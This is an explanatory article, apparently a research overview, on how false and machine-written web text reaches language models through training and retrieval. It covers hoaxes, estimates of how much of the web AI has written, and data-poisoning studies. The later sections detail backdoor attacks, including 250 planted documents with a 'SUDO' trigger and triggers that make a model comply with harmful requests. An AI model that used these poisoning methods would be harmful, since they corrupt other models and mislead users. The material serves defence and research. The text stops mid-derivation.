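# How false and machine-generated web text affects what AI models believe, and how to defend against it

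## How do false statements on the web reach an AI model?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one piece at a time, how a text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and much of what they can tell users about the world comes from text that people and machines have put on the web. Some of that text is false, and it can get into an assistant's answers by two routes. Developers may have included it in the corpus, the body of text used to train the model, and so left a trace of the false claim in the model's weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output). Or a search tool may find the text while the model is answering a question and add it to the model's input.

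In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented and said was caused by computer screens. They left plenty of clues that it was fake. The name given for the lead author translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers states that its contents are fiction. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

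### The route through the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits a web-scale corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The program adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss, repeating this over trillions of tokens.

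Truth appears nowhere in that calculation. If the text reads "The capital of France is Berlin", the same procedure raises the probability of "Berlin". (Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on sentences of exactly this form.) On a subject like the capital of France, repetition does much of the work of protecting the model. Take a simplified case in which the opening words occur 100 times in the corpus, 99 times with "Paris" after them and once with "Berlin". If p is the probability of "Paris", the total loss is

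−99 ln p − ln(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = 0.99. The one false sentence costs the truth one percentage point.

Real models generalise across wordings and do not simply reproduce counts, but the simplified case shows why a model is more likely to learn an obscure falsehood than a false statement about France. When crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) first found bixonimania, almost everything written about it came from its inventors. Their admission that a paper was fiction would not have helped much, because it counts in the loss as one more sentence to predict and does not reduce the weight of the rest of the paper.

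A model stores the information it learns in pretraining in its parameters, or weights, and questions can draw that information out. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls this information by its common name, parametric knowledge. A developer cannot look up the entry for bixonimania and delete it, as they could in a database, and the weights don't record which page a claim came from.

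A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant until developers post-train it. They train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, which gives better answers higher scores. Post-training changes how the model uses what it has stored, and it can teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. But it can directly correct only a small share of individual facts, and nobody preparing the examples is likely to think of an imaginary eyelid disease like bixonimania. The false claim may well survive, so the model could still offer bixonimania as the answer months later, when a user with no search tool switched on asks about sore eyes and pink eyelids.

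### The route through retrieval

Developers fix the training corpus some time before they release a model, so the weights contain nothing about later events. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply this missing information when a user asks a question. The system turns the question into a search query, and a search engine ranks pages from the web or a private collection. The system then copies passages from the top results into the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from that input. This process does not change the model's weights.

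The bixonimania preprint can reach a model through web search without a training run, if it ranks high enough for the system to fetch it and the model then adopts its content. Both can happen fast. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a page on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, invented a contest in South Dakota, and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a rival article about a later contest, but failed. Germain guesses that his page had more weight in search by then, partly because the BBC had run his article explaining the hoax, which would mean that the debunking helped the false claim rank.

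The problem is older than ChatGPT. Tian and Rizoiu write that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading web pages.

Bixonimania seems more likely to have reached AI answers in April 2024 through retrieval than through training, at least in products that search the web. A few months is a short time for a claim to pass through a corpus, a training run and a release. Either route can produce the same sentence, so the answers alone do not show which one was responsible. The practical test is to switch search off and ask again.

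The two routes, training and retrieval, need different defenses because the defender knows different things on each. A developer preparing a training corpus handles trillions of tokens before anyone has asked a question. The developer cannot tell which claims will matter, and so works mostly on whole sources or classes of document, for example by dropping a site, removing duplicates, or giving an encyclopedia extra weight. Any false claim the model learns stays in its weights until further training changes it. A retrieval system has the question and a handful of passages, so it can check the particular claim and the site behind it, and it stops fetching a bad page once the page leaves the index. But it has to repeat the checking for every question, which takes time and money, and cleaning the training data does not remove a page that went up yesterday. Looking for hacking is also not enough.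 Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that security tools for AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as browsing and buying) mostly search web pages for hidden commands. That search would miss a page that offers an air ticket for £100 and falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days, because the page contains no command. The agent cannot detect the lie from the wording, so it needs outside evidence about the seller.

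### Four kinds of suspect text

*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) follows common usage in defining misinformation as false or misleading information, regardless of intent. This definition is sensible for a fact-checker, but it doesn't suit someone trying to keep a model accurate, because it groups accidental errors with deliberate attacks and leaves out accurate machine-written text, which people often complain about alongside misinformation.

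The oldest source of false statements on the web is people writing for other people. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The number came from a police update, quoted by Tian and Rizoiu, about 183 people facing legal action. Police had charged 24 people over fires they alleged were deliberate. The posts turned legal action into arrests and counted all 183 people as arsonists. They were written for other Facebook users, so any effect on a language model would be a side effect. The same is true of most rumours and of satire, which its authors don't intend anyone to believe.

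Machine errors enter the web when somebody publishes a model's mistake as fact. Models sometimes produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and they also repeat false statements they have picked up. This would happen if a clinic used a chatbot to write its advice page and ended up warning patients about bixonimania. Marchal and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent compiling a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then take in the report and spread it. All of this can happen without anyone meaning harm. "Generated falsehood" is a useful name for any false statement in machine-written text, whether or not someone intended to deceive.

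In data poisoning, someone deliberately places text in a corpus to change how models that learn from it behave. Sometimes the text plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The equivalent in retrieval is a planted passage, a document that someone adds to a searchable collection to steer the answers to chosen questions. The bixonimania preprints and the hot dog article are benign examples. Schlichtkrull uses "botbait" to mean disinformation made specifically for AI agents. For example, some sellers on online marketplaces have posted fake listings with a warning to keep human shoppers away, but an automated buyer may still pay. Poisoners can write the text themselves or have a model write it, and they can mislead by leaving things out, even if every sentence is true.

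Some machine-written text is accurate. For example, the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in an incident database, includes a correct summary of Germain's hoax labelled "AI generated". Text like this doesn't make a model believe false things, but it raises a separate concern called model collapse. When developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the new models lose rare content, and later their quality declines.

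A claim can move from one of these groups to another. Bixonimania was planted deliberately. It became a human error when some scientists cited the preprints, evidently without reading them, and a machine error when chatbots repeated it. It now also has a Wikipedia page, and accurate articles about the hoax repeat the name. This is a problem for simple filters. For example, a filter that removed all machine-written text would throw out the OECD's correct summary and keep the Facebook posts about arsonists.

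### Epistemic security

Protection against such threats is usually called epistemic security ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, a report published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. They were concerned with whether a democracy can act together in a pandemic or on climate change. They list both "adversaries and blunderers" as people who interfere with its decisions, a distinction close to the one between poisoning and honest error.

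Policy researchers still use "epistemic security" in this social sense. The think tank Demos uses it to mean a society's collective ability to produce and exchange trustworthy information. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) illustrates it with an imaginary run on British banks that false reports and deepfakes help cause.

Security has a different sense when the party to protect is a model. Schlichtkrull uses the term "cognitive security" for agents. Acquisition now means what crawlers collect and what retrieval fetches. Society spreads assessment over editors, scientists and sceptical readers, but for a model, developers have to build it. A doctor who reads the bixonimania paper can notice the mention of the Starship Enterprise and stop reading, whereas next-word prediction includes no such step. The model's mistake harms the person with sore eyes, so securing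 the model is mostly a means of securing its users. The two senses are also connected over time, because *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a loop in which the output of current systems can become evidence for future ones.

### Measuring truthfulness and calibration

Researchers often say that a model "believes" a claim. The word is harmless if it means only that the model tends to answer and act as if the claim were true, though Marchal and colleagues note that some philosophers deny that AI systems can hold justified beliefs.

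Truthfulness, as Marchal and colleagues use the term, means avoiding false assertions, which is different from honesty. A model that learned about bixonimania from the preprints and repeats the claim has not deceived anyone in any meaningful sense, but its statement is still false. The basic way to measure truthfulness is to ask a model questions with known answers and count the false replies. A model that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score, so a useful test also reports how often the model answers. Searching replies for the correct word is also unreliable, because one reply can name both Paris and Berlin. Tian and Rizoiu sort replies under six labels: truth, injected falsehood, conflicting assertions, abstention, other answer and invalid response.

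They also compare probabilities directly. If a is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the true answer, and b is the same for the false one, the preference for the falsehood is b / (a + b). With a = 0.03 and b = 0.01 it is 0.25, so the model favours the true answer. This measure compares only those two answers, so it is not the chance that the model will write the false one. The model may well write something else.

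Calibration concerns confidence. A model is well calibrated if the claims it holds at 80% turn out right 80% of the time. Testers either ask the model to state a percentage or read off the probability that it assigned to its answer. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
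| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Each group's gap is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers. A perfect score is zero, and here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

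The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The score here is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better, and a model with 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25 whatever its accuracy.

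The two measures can rank models differently. A second model that gets the same six questions right but assigns 60% confidence to all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, since 60% of its answers are correct. Its Brier score would be (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24, slightly worse than the first model's. Although the second model is perfectly calibrated, its identical confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to trust. The first model's scores do help separate its better answers from its worse ones, despite being overconfident. ECE also depends on how testers group the answers. With five answers in a group, accuracy can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so a real test needs far more than ten questions.

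Suppose the first model picks up a false claim, by either route, and one of its four correct answers at 90% confidence becomes a wrong answer at the same confidence. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.25, and the Brier score rises from 0.225 to 0.305. If the model had given the same wrong answer at 50% confidence, the Brier score would have risen only to 0.249.

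## How much of the web is machine-written, and how much planted text gets into training data?

The amount of false machine-written text that crawlers can collect depends on how much of the web is machine-written and how often that text is wrong. Since 2025, several groups have estimated the machine-written share, with results from 10% to 50%. Researchers have studied the error rate far less.

### Five counts of machine-written text

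Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026) estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were mainly AI-generated. Graphite is a search marketing agency, so it has a commercial stake in the subject. It drew a random sample of 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that many developers use to train AI models. Each article had at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite ran the articles through three commercial detectors and averaged the results.

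An earlier edition, from October 2025, relied on a single detector, Surfer. According to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, Surfer wrongly flagged about 4.2% of human articles and missed about 0.6% of machine-written ones. Its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average. Even so, they were far below Europol's 2022 forecast that 90% of online content would be machine-generated in 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

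The largest academic count, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure. It sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The estimate was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

The figures differ mainly because Graphite counted new articles, while Visokay's team counted every page in the crawl, however old. Pew Research Center's essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of figure. In July 2026, 10% of all English pages showed signs of AI authorship, but the share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be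 typical. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found a share of roughly 35% among English pages new to the Internet Archive by mid-2025.

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) found that machines had written most of the prose on 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. It judged each site by testing 15 of its pages.

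All five counts rely on detectors, which use style to classify text as human-written or machine-written. A detector can wrongly label human writing as machine-written (a false positive) or machine writing as human-written (a miss).

| Count | Sample | Detector | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 55,400 dated English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | 1.4–1.8% | 0.1–2.0% |
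| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages | Open Pangram; also Binoculars for pages with English | 4.5% and 3.0% on English-only pages | 28% and 27% on English test texts; 64% on other languages (Open Pangram) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages | Open Pangram | About 1% | No figure |
| Dolezal and colleagues | 33 monthly samples of new English pages | Pangram v3 | None in small tests | None in small tests, for texts over 50 words |
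| He, Govindan and colleagues | 117,069 English sites | Binoculars | 0.12% of sites | 1.5–2.6% of sites by older models; 100% for several 2026 models |

### How far detector error can shift the figures

Suppose a share p of pages is machine-written. The detector catches a share s of those pages and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share it flags, q, is then

q = s p + f (1 − p)

and rearranging gives p = (q − f) / (s − f).

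Visokay and colleagues correct for detector errors in their statistical model. They estimate the false positive rate from crawls before 2022, when there was very little machine-written text to find, and the miss rate from collections of texts whose origin they know. Pew's 10% is the share flagged as machine-written, without this correction. Open Pangram caught 72% of English machine text in Visokay's tests. With that detection rate and an assumed false positive rate of 1%, Pew's corrected share would be 12.7%.

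That is still far below 32.8%, although both groups ran Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl a month apart. Missed pages alone would explain the gap only if Pew's detector caught about 28% of machine-written pages. The choice of pages and text probably explains some of it. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which would raise the share, since AI text is about twice as common on long pages as on short ones. They also removed menus and other boilerplate before testing, and set the detector's threshold differently. So by the summer of 2026, AI had written or helped write somewhere between a tenth and a third of English pages, and it is hard to narrow that range.

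Detectors also do better on test collections than on real sites. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) found that the detector Pangram made no mistakes on curated texts, but flagged 55.2% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists and experts had documented as AI-generated. Some of those articles may have had human writers, so the true miss rate could be lower than 44.8%.

Free detectors do worse on text from newer models. When He, Govindan and colleagues built 67 sites with Wix's overhauled AI site builder in September 2026, their method caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, against about $300 for Binoculars. The researchers therefore treat their 20.9% estimate as a lower bound.

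The counts are not fully independent. Four of the five use a Pangram detector, so any systematic error in Pangram's detectors would affect several of them at once. Pangram also gave three of the teams free access, credits or a grant. Two of those teams state that the company had no say in their research, and there is no sign that it did.

Estimates of the trend also differ. Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share has stayed near half since early 2025, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 since then. Both could be right, because if machines write half of all new pages, their share of all pages will keep rising towards half for years. But that rise should slow as the share nears half, so the acceleration needs another cause, such as a growing volume of new pages or faster uptake on pages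 that aren't articles.

Machine-written text is most common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many well-linked domains link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. On .gov and .edu domains, about 6% of pages contained AI text.

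Money seems to be a common motive. He, Govindan and colleagues found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the others. One group of 18 sites with a shared advertising account had published over 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its posts to a single invented author.

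### How much of it is false?

None of these shares measures how much text is false, because they include accurate articles that a person wrote and AI polished, as well as pages that nobody checked.

Dolezal and colleagues tested accuracy by using a model to extract up to five checkable claims from each page and recruiting 50 people to look for evidence. The share of refuted claims was not significantly higher in months with more machine-written text, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19, p = 0.27). Most of the American adults they surveyed expected more machine-written text to go with more errors.

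This was a weak test. Each of the 50 checkers handled five articles, so they covered at most 250, or fewer than eight per month on average over the 33 months. With 33 data points, a correlation must reach about 0.34, positive or negative, to be statistically significant. Claims for which the checkers found too little evidence did not count as errors, and obscure inventions like bixonimania could easily fall into that category. The result makes a dramatic rise in errors unlikely, but the test could have missed a moderate one.

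The share of machine-written text that is false is therefore still unknown, but even a low rate would mean many false pages. Common Crawl snapshots contain an average of 1.59 billion pages long enough to be included in Visokay's count. If 24% of them are machine-written and one in a hundred of those has a serious error, nearly four million machine-written pages have serious errors. Human writers make serious errors too, so the effect on a corpus depends on whether machines make more of them, and the monthly comparison was too coarse to show this.

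### From a web page to a training corpus

Developers extract the text from crawled web pages and discard much of it before training, so a false claim can be widespread on the web and still be rare in a training corpus. Early work on web-scale poisoning got around this by targeting sources that developers were known to use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list can decide what later downloaders receive from that domain. The paper also considers malicious edits to Wikipedia, which many corpora include.

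Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, however. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the Olmo 3 models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the rest through pages that belong to other people. Their main case is public comments. They estimate the chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus by multiplying three probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

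P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can put text on a web page. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 Common Crawl pages and found comments on 3.4% of them.

P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software converts the page to plain text, removing navigation and boilerplate. To measure this without altering live sites, the researchers replaced real comments in archived pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. The conversion kept 71.9% of the pairs.

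P(not filtered) is 5.5%, which is the product of three filters from the Dolma 3 pipeline:

- Rule-based filters drop pages from blocked addresses, and pages with unsuitable lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition. They passed 28.8% of the pages.
- English filters require a language classifier to give the page more than a 65% probability of being English, and the text to contain at least two very common English words. They passed 40.4% of what was left.
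- A quality classifier scores the page, and the score must beat a threshold set for its topic. It passed 47.1% of the remainder.

A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. For a million crawled pages, the numbers work out like this:

| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 1,000,000 |
| Page has comments | 34,000 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | 7,040 |
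| English filters | 2,840 |
| Quality classifier | 1,340 |

So P(included) is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The filters remove most of the pages, but they don't check whether the text is true. They score the whole page, so a short comment on a decent article benefits from the article's quality. A page with a test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 0.003 on the quality classifier, above the threshold of about 0.00001 for its topic. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with planted ones.

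Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison is rough because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the corpus. The filters also remove many pages without planted text, so planted pages could make up more than 0.13% of what remains.

The figure could also be too high. It assumes that someone plants text on every page that has comments, and that no moderator or spam filter removes the text before a crawler arrives. In another tally in the paper, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. Counting only that proportion would lower the estimate to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. The filtering figures also come from a single pipeline, and a commercial developer's pipeline may filter more strictly.

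An attacker may need far less than the full 0.13%, because earlier work planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 crawled pages to get 250 into the corpus, and most of those pages would have no comments.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that Common Crawl does not capture the text of online advertisements, which anyone can pay to place on thousands of other people's pages. Advertising networks fill their slots by running a script when a browser opens the page, but Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts. Among more than a million advertising slots in its archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

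They then loaded 10,000 pages in a crawler that does run scripts. Most ad slots filled, but 75.9% of them held the ad in a separate frame that the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% had readable text, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, with none from advertisers.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Rewriting removed most odd strings. Random characters, planted to make a model produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents. In text meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70.0%.

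Plain claims that one brand is better than another survived rewriting in 65.3% of documents. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so it can improve the wording of a false statement in ordinary English and leave the claim intact. Rewriting is therefore more useful against backdoors than against misinformation.

### What the planted text does to a model

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3 to test whether planted comments change a model trained on them. They mixed in short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. These exchanges made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of training tokens. For each pair, they wrote 60 examples, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. The test compares the probabilities a model gives to two answers that are identical except for swapped brand names.

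Models trained without planted text chose the favoured brand 52% to 55% of the time before post-training. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, compared with a clean model of the same size at the same stage.

| Parameters | Before: 0.001% | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After: 0.001% | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
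| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

("Before" and "after" refer to post-training, here supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text.)

Before post-training, the highest dose moved models of every size by about 20 points. Post-training removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At lower doses, the largest model kept more, about a fifth. But these remaining shifts are only two or three points on a test with 20 questions per brand pair, so some of that may be noise.

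The format of the planted text also affected how much of the shift remained after post-training. The results in the table come from exchanges with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. The same text without labels shifted the models about as much before post-training. After post-training, at the 0.1% dose, it had almost no effect on the two largest models (+0.1 and −0.3 points), while text labelled only "Q" and "A" still added 2.8 and 2.2 points.

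That result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to commercial assistants, which have far more than 1.3 billion parameters and go through different post-training. The experiment also tested only mild preferences between brands, and a specific false claim, such as the one about bixonimania, might last longer.

The doses in this experiment are shares of tokens, while the 0.13% is a share of documents, and a comment is only a small part of its page. If 0.13% of a corpus's documents each contained a planted comment of 37.5 words, and the average document had 1,000 words, the comments would make up about 0.005% of the text. That is between the two lower doses, and to reach it a campaign would have to plant a comment on every page that has comments.

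A fixed share also means more planted text for a larger model. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a dose of 0.001% was roughly 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. This may be why the lowest dose had almost four times as much effect on the largest model before post-training.

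## How few planted documents change a model?

Graf and colleagues measured their doses as shares of training tokens, as was usual in poisoning research. That unit makes sense if extra clean text dilutes whatever an attacker has planted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found almost no dilution. In their main experiment, 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model they trained, even though the largest corpus had more than 40 times as many tokens as the smallest.

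### The 250-document backdoor

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found best for a fixed computing budget, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. To separate the effect of corpus size from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which made the smallest corpus 6 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

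Each planted document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until a prompt contains the trigger, then produces gibberish. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the work, suggests that someone might put such a trigger on a website to make models unusable when they retrieve its pages.

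The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 20 is as hard to predict as a series of picks from 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

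The attack failed in every model with 100 planted documents. It succeeded in every model with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts published by Anthropic suggest that 100 documents may have been almost enough. The two largest models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250.

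Together, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus, and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

### Why the unit matters

Larger models are usually trained on more text, so an attacker would have to plant more documents if the attack requires a fixed share of the corpus, but not if it requires a fixed count. The table assumes that 250 documents are enough in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and shows how many an attacker would need in larger ones in each case.

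| Corpus | If the share must stay the same | If the count stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | About 5,400 | 250 |
| 10 trillion tokens | About 208,000 | 250 |

The developers of the largest models are the most exposed if an attack depends on the number of planted documents, because a larger corpus includes more web pages that outsiders can write on, while the attacker needs no more documents. If it depends instead on the planted documents' share of the corpus, these developers are the safest, because their corpora dilute the planted text the most. The results support the middle row of the last column. The bottom row is an extrapolation, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models larger than 13 billion parameters.

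Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the planted documents' smaller share of the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 600-million-parameter model also needed about the same number of planted documents when the team changed only the amount of clean text.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main obstacle is getting text collected and past the filters, which removed most of Graf and colleagues' planted comments. Writing enough text is easier, because anyone who can get one page into a corpus can make that page longer.

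### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5% of training samples. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had trained on, and very little on how much clean text came between them.

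They then took copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches containing only planted text. All three learned the switch within about four batches, although the last copy had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Each planted sample had less effect when more of them were packed into a batch. The researchers think this is because a model adjusts its weights once per batch, so tighter packing means fewer adjustments for the same number of samples.

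Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a trigger followed the request. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of planted examples needed barely changed. They fitted a formula for the attack success rate, which here is the share of triggered requests that the model obeys:

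success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of planted examples. For an 80% success rate, b is about 30 when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas might fit the data about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how weakly b depends on n.

The number of planted examples needed depended more on how the model was trained than on the amount of clean data. When the team used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, 50 to 90 planted examples succeeded more than 80% of the time at every dataset size. But when they raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to 16 times its lowest setting, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

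### What later clean training removes

Further training on clean data slowly weakens a backdoor. After Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell gradually, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the planted samples. In the Llama experiment, they put all the planted examples at the start, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

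Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in Pythia. The examples did not contain the trigger, but the researchers could choose them only because they knew the backdoor produced German. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does can't aim the training this way.

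The team did not put the 72 models in the gibberish experiment through realistic post-training. The 250-document result therefore applies to freshly pretrained models, and a finished assistant might no longer have the backdoor.

### Backdoors and false claims face different competition

Planted documents that train a model to produce gibberish after a rare trigger have no competing evidence in the corpus, because clean pages don't contain the trigger. A false claim about France, however, competes with every page that states the fact correctly.

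The simplified case from the opening section, in which a model's probabilities follow the counts in its corpus, shows what this does to the dose. If 250 documents follow the trigger with gibberish and no document follows it with anything else, the loss is lowest when the model gives gibberish a probability of 1. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text changes nothing. But if k planted sentences give the capital of France as Berlin and N other sentences give it as Paris, the loss is lowest when the probability of "Berlin" is

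k / (N + k)

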